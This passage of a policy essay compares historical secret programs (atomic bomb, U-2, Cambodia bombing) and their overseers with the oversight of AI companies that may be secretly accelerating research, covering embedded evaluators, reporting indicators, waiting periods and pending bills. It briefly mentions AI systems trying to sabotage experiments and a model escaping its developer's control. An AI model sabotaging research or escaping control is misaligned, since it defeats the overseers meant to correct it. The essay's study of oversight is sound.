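Giving a range, and the probability that the truth falls inside it, is one habit that would have reduced the older errors. It works for estimating a rate of progress as well as the date of a new device. Burr recounts that after the Soviet test, the CIA's director told Congress the estimate had been off by only "a few months". He could say this because his agency had named mid-1950 as a possible date. A senator who had heard the most probable date, mid-1953, called the estimate a very bad mistake. If the analysts had given mid-1950 a probability, Congress could have judged how badly they had done.

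The September 1961 missile estimate was better. The analysts explained that their low figure, 10 launchers, allowed for only a few at the test range and perhaps one other site, and that their high figure, 25, allowed for sites they had not yet found. A reader could see which new discovery would change the estimate. An AI analyst could do the same by giving, say, a 20% chance that a company's progress is less than 1.3 times the old pace, a 60% chance that it is 1.3 to 3 times that pace, and a 20% chance that it is faster.

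Analysts should also ask what else could have produced the evidence. The Iraqi tubes could have been for centrifuges, but they matched known rockets exactly. A sudden improvement in a company's models could come from automated research, a larger training run, or a discovery by human staff. If more computing power explains the jump, progress should slow once the company stops enlarging its training runs. Automated research should keep models improving faster even when training compute grows at its usual rate.

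Finally, analysts can write down in advance what would change their minds. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 30% chance that a company's research has sped up. They think the next model has a 60% chance of showing an unusually large improvement if it has, and a 20% chance if it hasn't. A large improvement should then raise their estimate to about 56%, and an ordinary one should lower it to about 18%. Someone whose estimate would rise in both cases is making the same mistake as the analysts who called the rockets a cover story.

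An advance test is less useful if the company can control the result. A company can keep its better models to itself, so an ordinary release should lower the estimate by less than in the example. A test based on records that independent evaluators choose and inspect would be harder to manipulate.

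## Programs known to rivals but hidden from the public

Outsiders estimating a hidden program's progress start with different information. A foreign government may have a spy inside, a competitor may have hired someone who worked there, and a legislator may know only what officials chose to say. Asking who a program is secret from is therefore more useful than asking whether it is secret. Sometimes the rival that officials most wanted to keep out knew about a program long before their own citizens did.

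| Program | Rival state | Legislature | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | Soviet spies reported on it from 1941 | A few leaders in 1944 | August 1945 |
| U-2 flights over the Soviet Union | Soviet radar detected them in July 1956 | Four members in 1956 | Soviet accusation in July 1956, American admission in May 1960 |
| Bombing of Cambodia | North Vietnamese troops were under the bombs from March 1969 | A few members in 1969, most in 1973 | Press report in May 1969, official admission in 1973 |
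| Chevaline warhead system | Unclear | January 1980 | January 1980 |

### Soviet spies and President Truman

Soviet intelligence heard about plans for an atomic bomb before the United States had decided to build one. John Cairncross, a secret Communist, was personal secretary to Lord Hankey, the minister whose committee supervised Britain's atomic research. The historian John Earl Haynes explains in an interview for Voices of the Manhattan Project that Cairncross passed Moscow the reports that reached Hankey's office. Smithsonian Magazine's *Spies Who Spilled Atomic Bomb Secrets* reports that an informant in the civil service told the Soviets within days about Britain's 1941 decision to start work on a bomb. Soviet spies also learned of the Manhattan Project before the FBI did.

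Moscow had been receiving reports on the atomic bomb project for about three and a half years before Harry Truman got his first full briefing on it. As a senator, Truman led a committee that investigated waste in military spending, but in 1943 he agreed to Secretary of War Stimson's request to drop an inquiry into the Hanford site. He became president on 12 April 1945 and was briefed on 25 April, in a meeting with Stimson and General Groves that lasted no more than 45 minutes, according to Wellerstein's *The Most Awful Responsibility*. When Truman told Stalin on 24 July that the United States had a powerful new weapon, Stalin replied casually that he hoped it would be used well against Japan. Atomic Archive attributes his composure to the reports he already had from Klaus Fuchs and other agents.

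Groves worried about Congress as well as foreign spies, because legislators who learned the cost might cut off the money. After the war he told Congress that his security staff had concentrated on preventing leaks and indiscretions rather than on finding disloyal employees. Legislators were also easier to keep out than Soviet agents, who recruited scientists, because legislators usually accepted a refusal to answer their questions.

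### The U-2 flights

Soviet radar detected the first U-2 flight over the USSR on 4 July 1956. On 10 July the Soviet ambassador protested to the State Department and told reporters that American military aircraft had flown over Minsk and several other cities. *Soviet Protest Rejected* (1956), in the New Zealand newspaper Press, reported his remarks and an unofficial denial from the US Air Force. The USSR also complained to the president of the UN Security Council in its *Letter dated 12 July 1956* (1956). Time covered the protest for American readers in *Diplomats at Work* (1956).

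The American public had heard the accusation that US planes were flying over the Soviet Union almost four years before a missile brought down Francis Gary Powers, but had no confirmation of it. In its formal reply, the United States denied that any of its "military planes" had flown over the country on the days in question. This was literally true, because the CIA ran the flights and used civilian pilots. The agency's director had told two senators about the plane that February and later told two representatives, and for four years they were the only members of Congress who officially knew.

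President Eisenhower had approved the flights partly because the CIA assured him that the Soviets would barely notice them. When this proved wrong, he worried less about Soviet protests than about Americans losing confidence in a government that had violated international law.

Secrecy also kept Americans arguing about a threat that the government had good evidence against. In July 1956, U-2s photographed nine Soviet bomber bases without finding any of the new heavy bombers the Air Force was warning about. The White House used this evidence to turn down requests for more American bombers, but the public dispute about the "bomber gap" continued because officials would not reveal their source. The Soviets knew about the flights and the size of their own bomber force, so the secrecy mainly kept the facts from the American public.

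The Soviets still lacked important details. They lost track of the plane near Moscow and Leningrad, and their protest described a twin-engine bomber. Sergei Khrushchev, the Soviet leader's son, recalls in *The Day We Shot Down the U-2* that his father feared the plane might carry an atomic bomb. The aircraft designer Andrei Tupolev correctly reasoned that a plane capable of such flights must have a narrow fuselage and long, thin wings, and could lift little more than a camera. The Soviets still needed almost four years to shoot down a U-2.

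### Cambodia and Chevaline

In March 1969 President Richard Nixon began secretly bombing North Vietnamese bases in Cambodia, which was officially neutral. B-52s flew more than 3,600 sorties there over fourteen months, while false Air Force records placed the strikes in South Vietnam. The North Vietnamese knew, but their government denied having troops in Cambodia and did not publicise the raids.

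The New York Times reported the bombing of Cambodia on 9 May 1969. The Nixon administration told a few sympathetic members of Congress but misled the rest. In 1973 the Pentagon was still giving senators records that left out the raids, until a former Air Force major, Hal Knight, testified that he had helped to falsify reports. Congress had therefore had access to an accurate newspaper story for four years but still lacked what it needed to hold anyone responsible.

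Chevaline is a weaker example because it is unclear what the Soviet government knew about it before it was made public. It was a British project to equip the country's submarine missiles with decoys and tougher warheads to get past the defences around Moscow. Governments of both main parties paid for it during the 1970s, but Parliament learned its name and its cost, about £1 billion, only in January 1980. The case does show that a government can hide an expensive program from its legislature.

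Britain even had a reason to reveal part of this secret to the Soviets, because a missile is a better deterrent if the other side believes it will get through. Britain could benefit if the Soviets knew it was improving its missiles, as long as they did not learn how to tell a decoy from a warhead.

### Why rivals stay silent

In *Secret Wars*, the political scientist Austin Carson explains why governments that discover a rival's secret often keep it instead of exposing it to embarrass the rival. He studies covert intervention, in which a state secretly helps one side in a foreign war. For two years during the Korean War, Soviet pilots secretly fought American pilots. In July 1952, American intelligence estimated that 25,000 to 30,000 Soviet military personnel were involved in the war, yet neither government told the public that their forces were fighting each other.

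Carson calls such silence "collusion", although the two sides usually reach it without an explicit agreement. If Americans had learned that Soviet pilots were killing their airmen, they might have demanded retaliation against the Soviet Union, which would have put pressure on the Soviet government to respond. Secrecy made it easier for both governments to hold back and let them signal to each other that they wanted to keep the war limited. War on the Rocks (2019) summarises Carson's view that most attempts at concealment don't fool the other governments involved, so the secrecy mostly keeps information from the public.

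Secrecy can help avoid a confrontation even when the rival already knows the secret, because knowing something is different from acknowledging it, a distinction Winter-Levy (2019) emphasises in *Keeping the Adversary's Secrets Secret*. Khrushchev had known about the American U-2 flights over the Soviet Union for years. Even after Soviet forces shot down Powers's plane, he was willing to attend a summit in Paris if Eisenhower denied personal knowledge of the flights and the United States apologised, according to the U.S. State Department's *U-2 Overflights and the Capture of Francis Gary Powers, 1960*. Instead, Eisenhower acknowledged on 11 May that he had known about the program, and defended it. Khrushchev could no longer ignore the flights without seeming to accept them, and the summit collapsed.

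Hiding a program from the public does not remove the danger it creates between governments. The U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* records that, after a Soviet protest about a flight in March 1958, Eisenhower worried that the Soviets could mistake such a flight for the start of a nuclear attack.

Pride can also keep a rival quiet. Sergei Khrushchev recalled that his father, Nikita, disliked protesting about the U-2 flights because he thought the Americans would enjoy Soviet helplessness. Nikita Khrushchev did not raise the flights when he met Eisenhower at Camp David in 1959, and the Soviets said nothing about another in April 1960. He publicised the May 1960 flight because he had a captured pilot and the plane's wreckage, which made the Americans look foolish instead.

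A government may also stay silent to protect its sources. American codebreakers learned from decrypted Soviet messages that Ted Hall, a physicist at Los Alamos, had spied for the Soviet Union. Hall did not confess, and the government never charged him because it would not reveal in court that it could read the messages. The public learned of his spying only in 1995.

These motives make a rival's silence poor evidence that nothing is happening. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 30% chance that an AI company is secretly accelerating, and that a foreign agency would have an 80% chance of discovering the acceleration. If the agency would announce any discovery, its silence should lower the observer's estimate to about 8%. But if it would announce only one discovery in ten, the estimate should fall only to about 28%.

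Companies can have similar reasons to keep a rival's secret. Carson gives the example of a firm that finds evidence of a competitor's tax evasion but stays quiet because exposing it could lead regulators to examine the whole industry. An AI company that learned from a new employee that a rival was accelerating might also stay quiet, especially if it was doing the same.

Carson's theory may fit an AI race less well than it fits the Korean War. In *Roundtable 11-18 on Secret Wars* (Goddard, 2020), a set of three reviews of Carson's book, John Schuessler credits the theory with explaining 12 of the 16 interventions that Carson studied, but argues that those were conflicts the great powers could tolerate losing. A government that thought advanced AI would decide its future might see more to gain from exposing a rival's program. For example, China could publicise an American lab's acceleration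 to strengthen calls in the United States to regulate it. Governments do sometimes accuse rivals publicly, as American agencies did in September 2026 when they accused Chinese companies of large-scale distillation.

### Spies inside AI companies

AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) argues that AI companies' secrecy could also leave rivals knowing more than the public. A model that can do AI research is most valuable to a thief before its release, since stealing it could save a rival months of waiting as well as the cost of training. Foreign governments therefore have strong reasons to spy on the companies, and they have professional spies and hackers to do it. Legislators have neither spies nor hackers and usually depend on what a company volunteers.

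The companies' defences may not keep such rivals out. RAND, an American research organisation, ranks AI security from level 1, which should stop amateur hackers, to level 5, which should withstand the most capable states. In 2025 Google described its Gemini 2.5 model as aligned with level 2. In 2023 a hacker with no known ties to a government broke into OpenAI's internal communications and learned how its researchers designed their models. In July 2025 a US government employee accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models. If an amateur or an accident can expose such information, an intelligence agency can probably get some of it.

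Courts have also dealt with suspected theft by insiders. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets. He had copied more than a thousand confidential files about the chips and software in Google's AI supercomputers while working with technology companies in China. In August 2025 xAI sued a former engineer, alleging he had taken secrets about its Grok models before accepting a job at OpenAI.

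These cases show that people try to take AI companies' secrets, but not that a foreign government knows how fast a particular company is progressing. Ding's files described the design of Google's machines. They could have saved a rival engineering work without revealing whether AI was speeding up Google's research. The 2023 break-in also concerned the design of models, and it happened before AI did much of the research. There seems to be no public case of a spy reporting a lab's rate of progress.

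The lack of such a case is weak evidence that no spy has done so. A company may not notice a theft or may keep it quiet, and a government that learns of one from a secret source may avoid a trial, as the American government did with Hall. Some states may well know more about the leading labs than most legislators do, but nobody outside the intelligence agencies can say how much more.

### What a rival can still learn

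Suppose a foreign agency knows that a company is accelerating its AI research. The company says it must keep the research secret from that country, but its secrecy hides the acceleration only from the public at home. The company may still have reason to withhold technical details, because a rival that knows about a program can benefit from learning how it works.

The Soviet atomic project is the clearest example. Soviet scientists knew that the Americans were building a bomb, but they still needed to learn how to make plutonium explode. Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall both gave the Soviets the design, which reassured them that it was not a trick. David Holloway estimated that without espionage they could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952. They tested one in 1949, so the stolen details may have saved them two or three years.

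Publication can help even a rival with excellent spies, because intelligence services share secret reports with very few people. Soviet leaders had known about the Manhattan Project for years, but many of the people who would build the Soviet reactors and plants had not. Thousands of engineers had to do that work without seeing the spies' reports, and the published Smyth Report gave them a general introduction and a list of problems to solve.

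A company also has several rivals, and they are unlikely to know the same things. A competitor in California, for example, would not necessarily learn anything from a leak to China's intelligence services. If each of five rivals has an independent 70% chance of already knowing a secret, the chance that all five know it is about 17%, so publishing it would probably help at least one of them.

A company can have a good reason to keep its training methods secret even after a spy has stolen some of them. The argument that secrecy mainly keeps the public ignorant is strongest for facts that rivals already know and that would not help them do the same work.

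### Separate reasons for hiding speed and method

A company's rate of progress is more likely than its methods to be known to rivals but hidden from the public. For example, a foreign agency might already be 80% sure that a lab has doubled its pace, while legislators think there is a 20% chance. If the lab confirmed the doubling, the agency would have little reason to change its plans, but the legislators might need to reconsider theirs completely. Neither group would learn how to train a better model from the announcement.

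Disclosing how fast a company is progressing could still prompt a rival that did not know about the acceleration to hurry to catch up. A company could reasonably give this as a reason for silence if its rivals did not know, but that reason weakens as evidence accumulates that they do. The case for protecting a method depends instead on whether more detail would save rivals time.

By late 2026, the American public was much better informed about AI acceleration than it had been about the atomic bomb in 1944. Anthropic and OpenAI had published measurements of their automation, METR had estimated Anthropic's pace, and employees had talked to reporters about unreleased models. Anyone, not only spies and competitors, could learn that research was speeding up.

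However, companies provided most of this information voluntarily, and they could stop. Leaks to the press would only partly replace it. If a company denied an anonymous account of how fast its AI work was progressing and withheld the evidence, legislators would be little better off than most of Congress was after the 1969 story about Cambodia.

Evidence for a rate of progress can reveal methods, but evaluators can still publish the rate itself, as METR did in its redacted assessment of Anthropic. Anthropic's concern about helping other developers would not alone have justified withholding that estimate. To justify hiding such a number, a company would have to explain what it would newly allow rivals to do.

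## Oversight of secret work by legislators and inspectors

A company has to justify hiding its rate of progress only if someone has the right to ask about it. Governments have given several kinds of overseers the right to ask about secret or dangerous work, but their powers differ greatly.

| Overseer | Could see | Could say | Could stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truman's wartime Senate committee (from 1941) | Military contracts and factories, but not the bomb project | Published reports on waste | Nothing directly |
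| Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1946–1977) | Nearly all of the atomic program | Little in public about weapons | Funding and new laws, through Congress |
| Church Committee (1975–1976) | Intelligence agencies' files, after bargaining with the White House | Long public reports, with some secrets removed | Nothing directly |
| Permanent intelligence committees (from 1976) | Most intelligence work | Little in public | Funding, through Congress |
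| Eight congressional leaders (from 1980) | The most sensitive covert operations | Almost nothing, even to their own staff | Almost nothing |
| Resident nuclear inspectors | The plant and its records, at any time | Mostly public reports | The regulator can shut the plant |
| Resident bank examiners | The bank's records and staff | Confidential findings | The regulator can forbid a practice |

### Senators who chose not to know

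Truman's committee could summon witnesses and demand documents, but Truman dropped its Hanford inquiry in 1943 after one telephone call from Stimson, the Secretary of War. Complaints about waste at Hanford led him to ask again in March 1944. Stimson refused, and in his diary called Truman "a nuisance". The committee had the legal power to press further, but with the war on, Truman took Stimson's word.

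In 1946 Congress created a joint committee of 18 members and required the new Atomic Energy Commission to keep it "fully and currently informed". No other committee knew as much about a secret program, but this one seldom criticized what it saw. Its members mostly wanted more bombs and reactors, and its chairman, Brien McMahon, pressed Truman to build the hydrogen bomb. Congress abolished the committee in 1977, by which time many people thought it was too close to the industry it oversaw.

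The CIA had no such committee. In April 1956 the Senate voted 59 to 27 against creating one. Leverett Saltonstall, who opposed it, told his colleagues that CIA officials were willing to talk, but that there were things he would rather not know. The agency's director had told him and one other senator about the U-2 that February.

This arrangement changed after the New York Times reported in December 1974 that the CIA had spied on Americans at home. The Senate set up a committee under Frank Church to investigate, and its staff of about 150 interviewed some 800 people in 15 months. The committee showed that the CIA had opened Americans' mail for two decades and that the NSA and its predecessors had been collecting international telegrams since 1945. Despite President Ford's objections, it also published a report on assassination plots. The Church Committee learned and disclosed far more than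 earlier overseers had, but much of what it exposed had been going on for 20 or 30 years.

The Senate and House created permanent intelligence committees, and a 1980 law required intelligence agencies to keep them "fully and currently informed." For exceptionally sensitive covert operations, the President may limit notice to eight leaders of Congress.

Officials held a similarly restricted briefing in July 2003 about the NSA's secret, warrantless surveillance of communications. Senator Jay Rockefeller, who attended, told Vice President Dick Cheney in a handwritten letter that he could not evaluate the program because he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and could not consult anyone who was. He kept a sealed copy and released it only after the New York Times revealed the program in December 2005. A legislator told in confidence that an AI company was moving "twice as fast" would have much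 the same difficulty. Without expert help, they could not tell what the company was comparing its speed with, or whether its evidence was good.

### Inspectors inside private companies

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan and colleagues) names two American regulators as possible models for AI: the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks. Both keep staff inside the companies they regulate.

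The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed inspectors at power plants since the late 1970s. The plant's owner must give them an office, let them move around as freely as its own employees, and not warn staff that an inspector is coming. The inspectors work for the government and move to another site after several years so that they don't grow too close to the people they oversee. Bank examiners have similar access at the largest banks but keep their findings confidential, since a public warning could start a run.

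On-site inspectors can miss a serious problem. In March 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin lining to hold in the pressure. The plant had resident inspectors at the time. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion on trades made in London, although the regulator had about 65 examiners at the bank. Senate investigators found that the bank had left information about the trades out of its reports to the regulator. METR had far fewer people at Anthropic, and it depended partly on what the company chose to show it.

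### The power to order access

The state owned the secret programs of the twentieth century. It employed or contracted the people who worked on them, kept the records and could order officials to show them to overseers. When the Church Committee argued with the White House about documents, both were part of the same government. AI companies own their models and records, so an outsider usually has to negotiate for access. Congress can subpoena a company, but it first has to know what to ask for, and the company can resist in court.

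Private ownership alone does not explain the difference, because most American nuclear plants and all the big banks are private too, and they must accept inspectors to keep the licence or charter they need to operate. In December 2026 no American statute made a company accept inspectors before it trained an AI model or used one internally.

State ownership gave overseers more access to a program but limited what they could say about it. Members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy were entitled to more secrets than METR has ever been, but they could not have told the public how quickly the bomb stockpile was growing, whereas METR was able to publish its estimate of Anthropic's pace. Combining a regulator's right of entry with METR's freedom to publish would be stronger than either alone, but the government would have to resist classifying its inspectors' findings.

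### Laws on internal use

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, comes closest to regulating secret acceleration in the United States. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must assess and manage "catastrophic risk resulting from the internal use" of their frontier models (quoted in Pistillo 2026, *Internal deployment in the AI Act*). They must also send the state's emergency office a summary of these assessments every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule.

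*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) points out that the law does not specify what a company has to disclose about its internal models. The law defines a catastrophe by deaths and damage, so a company whose research had doubled in speed could omit this from its summary if it did not think the speedup made a catastrophe more likely. The public does not see the summaries.

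New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, gives companies 72 hours to report a serious safety incident. California normally allows 15 days. But an acceleration that goes to plan is not an incident, so faster reporting would not reveal it. Chan and colleagues cite both state laws and the EU's code of practice to argue that existing rules either cover internal AI research inadequately or do not specify which indicators companies must report.

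The European code, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies can follow it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. A company that follows it must report how it has used a model and expects to use it, including to develop other models, which covers automated research. Charnock and colleagues note that the code does not say how much detail to give. A company might meet the requirement by writing "We use it to write and test code," however fast its research was moving.

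Pistillo considers it an open question whether the AI Act covers a model that a company uses only internally. The act applies to companies that put an AI system into service, which can include using it themselves. But it exempts models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research, as well as research on a model before it reaches the market. A company could argue that a model that does only AI research fits the scientific research exemption almost perfectly. Even a model that the company later releases may have done months of internal work first. GPT-4, for example, was available inside OpenAI for six months before its public release.

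Companies can also disagree with regulators about which events they must report. Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* says that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a public library of software, and that the company has not said whether it told EU officials about a breach of an Australian government health portal that June. The institute thinks uncertainty about what the act requires may be part of the reason.

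### METR at Anthropic and four assessors at OpenAI

Because the laws require so little, most of what outsiders know about internal research comes from voluntary arrangements. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called in September for every leading AI company to give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, and committed Anthropic to doing so immediately. He compared these evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks.

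In October six METR employees began working at Anthropic with company equipment, desks and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) explains that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish but can require them to remove certain sensitive details. For the November assessment of Anthropic's speed, this right covered any information that was not already public. METR could say that Anthropic had removed something and whether a conclusion depended heavily on it. Readers could therefore see where evidence was missing, which Congress could not do when the Pentagon left the Cambodian raids out of its records.

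Anthropic also works with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. In mid-November OpenAI announced that it would admit four "embedded assessors": METR, Apollo Research, and the AI research organisations Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI and publishes independently. OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay before publication. A delay matters more when progress is fast, because the company may have a better model by the time a finding about its best one is published.

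Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that the comparison with banks is badly misleading because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can take back whatever authority it grants. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a building that also hosts some of them. Gyges thinks the rules on accountants' independence would probably disqualify METR.

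Gyges is right that METR cannot stop anything. A bank that shut out its examiners would risk losing its charter, whereas Anthropic would risk only embarrassment if it shut out METR. That embarrassment might be considerable, because evaluators who had lost their access could say so, and outsiders would have good reason to be suspicious. Outsiders get no such warning about a company that never let evaluators in.

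*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's SI ("super intelligence") Force has given leading developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. But an auditor may be reluctant to offend the company that chooses and pays it.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also need employees who will talk to them. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

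The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety, according to the Associated Press. Korbak said that OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's statements to staff about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders cannot settle the dispute without the messages and the investigation's findings. The two accounts may also overlap, because someone could break a confidentiality rule while honestly discussing safety. Whoever is right, an employee who has watched three colleagues lose their jobs may be more careful about what they tell an evaluator. OpenAI let in its four assessors just weeks later.

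Nuclear workers have firmer protection than AI employees. Federal law bars their employers from punishing them for taking a safety concern to the regulator's inspectors. SB 53 protects some AI employees who report a catastrophic danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues, but it does not cover reports to a private evaluator such as METR.

### Standard reports on automation

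Chan and colleagues want governments to consider making AI companies report standard indicators of automation to officials and outside auditors. An earlier paper, *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, by a smaller team that Chan and colleagues formed, proposes 14 of them. They recommend four as promising candidates for confidential reports to governments:

- how the company divides its computing power among different activities
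- what share of its research spending goes on computing rather than people
- how far it relies on AI in important decisions, such as what to train next
- how often its AI systems have tried to subvert the research, for example by sabotaging an experiment

Companies would have to report how they divide their computing power, which satellite photographs cannot show. A company that increased the power it used for research from 300 to 600 megawatts without adding a building would have to report the change. No single indicator is conclusive, so the paper recommends reading them together. For example, a fall in the number of researchers would be better evidence of automation if the computing power that AI researchers use jumped at the same time.

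The main objection is that the reports would contain valuable secrets. Figures on a company's computing can reveal its research strategy or the start of a new training run. Charnock and colleagues add that if a company publicly disclosed a large shift towards internal use, its competitors might speed up their own automated research. They suggest publishing only rough summaries and giving regulators the rest in confidence. That would protect the secrets, but the public would again have to trust a few informed people, as it did under the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy.

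### How much happens between two reports

Even a complete report describes only past work. If a company reports every three months, the faster it works, the more progress it can make between reports.

| Speed compared with the old pace | Old-pace progress between quarterly reports | Reporting interval needed to keep this to three months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 months | 3 months |
| 2 | 6 months | about 6½ weeks |
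| 8 | 24 months | about 11 days |

If AI progress runs at eight times its old speed, a regulator who reads every quarterly report on the day it arrives can be two years of ordinary progress behind. If the company needs another month to write the report, the gap grows to 32 months. Ten years' worth of progress would occur before an inquiry as long as the Church Committee's published anything.

A company could instead report whenever its models had improved by a fixed amount. Anthropic's models used to gain about 15.5 points a year on the company's capability index. If a report were due after every four points, the company would submit about four a year at that pace, eight at twice the pace and 31 at eight times the pace. The regulator would need enough staff, or good enough AI, to read them. As a compromise, Charnock and colleagues propose that companies report benchmark scores after every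 major update to an internal model or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner.

### A waiting period for new models

Slowing the company down is another way to help overseers keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a federal law that combines risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and measures to pace the frontier. Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable new model to improve the capabilities of future ones, and a government agency could lengthen the wait. Amodei opposes a general pause, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first.

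Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Amodei says this freed staff to work on security, and that they found and fixed more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems.

Critics object that the wait would delay dangerous AI very little, because research continues with the previous model. Suppose the previous model lets a company work at twice its original pace, and the new one would raise this to 2.2 times. In a 60-day wait, the company makes 120 days of progress at its original pace instead of 132, so it loses only 12 days of such progress.

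The losses add up over several generations of models, but perhaps not to much. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Lifland generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, calculate that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Both estimates come from models built by the AI Futures Project, so their agreement is weak confirmation. Lifland still supports the idea and wants a longer wait, while Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds 14 days inadequate almost beyond words.

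The rule might do more to prevent concealment than to slow progress. To show that it had waited, a company would have to record when it finished each model and when it first used that model for research. Outsiders need those dates to distinguish fast progress from a long delay before release. But the rule would need inspectors, because no one can tell from outside a data center which model its chips are running.

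### Public release before internal use

Patel's 90-day rule would amend Amodei's proposal by requiring a company to keep its model publicly available during the waiting period. Outsiders could then test every model used to build the next one, without relying on an evaluator's report. A company could no longer sell an older model while using a newer, unreleased one for its research.

The main objection is that some models may be too dangerous to release, because a determined user might bypass the safeguards and get help with a biological weapon. Patel replies that a company whose safeguards are too weak for the public should not trust the same model to build the next generation. He would give companies time to add safeguards before release, and would let the public version refuse to do advanced AI research so that foreign competitors could not use it to improve their own models.

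The reply is persuasive about a model that might escape its developer's control, because such a model is at least as dangerous inside the company as outside. It is weaker on deliberate misuse. A company can choose and watch a few thousand employees, but a public model may have hundreds of millions of users, and the danger exists if even one of them wants a weapon. Release also lets rivals copy the model's outputs. When the danger is misuse, a compromise might be to give government testers access instead of the public, but outsiders would then again have to trust someone else's account of the model.

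### The bills before Congress

By early December 2026 members of Congress had put forward three serious bills on advanced AI, none of which had become law. According to Hashim and colleagues, each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for testing advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. But an earlier version of one of them, the FRONTIER Act, aimed to set uniform national standards instead of a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Amodei wants a federal law to leave states free to go further in most areas, in a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026).

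The revised FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, is the least prescriptive bill. It sets no binding federal safety standards, so a company could disclose a risk and carry on anyway. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a company to get approval before releasing an advanced model. This would do little against secret acceleration, because a company that keeps its best model internal would never need approval.

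The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, directly covers AI companies' internal use of their models. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before the companies used them, even internally. The Commerce Department's AI testing centre could limit how fast a company's capabilities grew and require a set level of human oversight, which in effect would let it ban fully automated research. The draft is closer to the rules for nuclear plants than any other current proposal.

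Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed law could let a government use such powers to slow research at every company except one it favoured. Hashim and colleagues think the bill's biggest problem is that most of its measures would start only after 18 months. In that time, companies would make three years' worth of ordinary progress if they worked at twice the old pace, and twelve years' worth at eight times the old pace. The Commerce Secretary's power to halt work by emergency order would start almost immediately. But if the evaluators are among the delayed measures, the secretary would hold that power for more than a year before having anyone inside a company to say when to use it.
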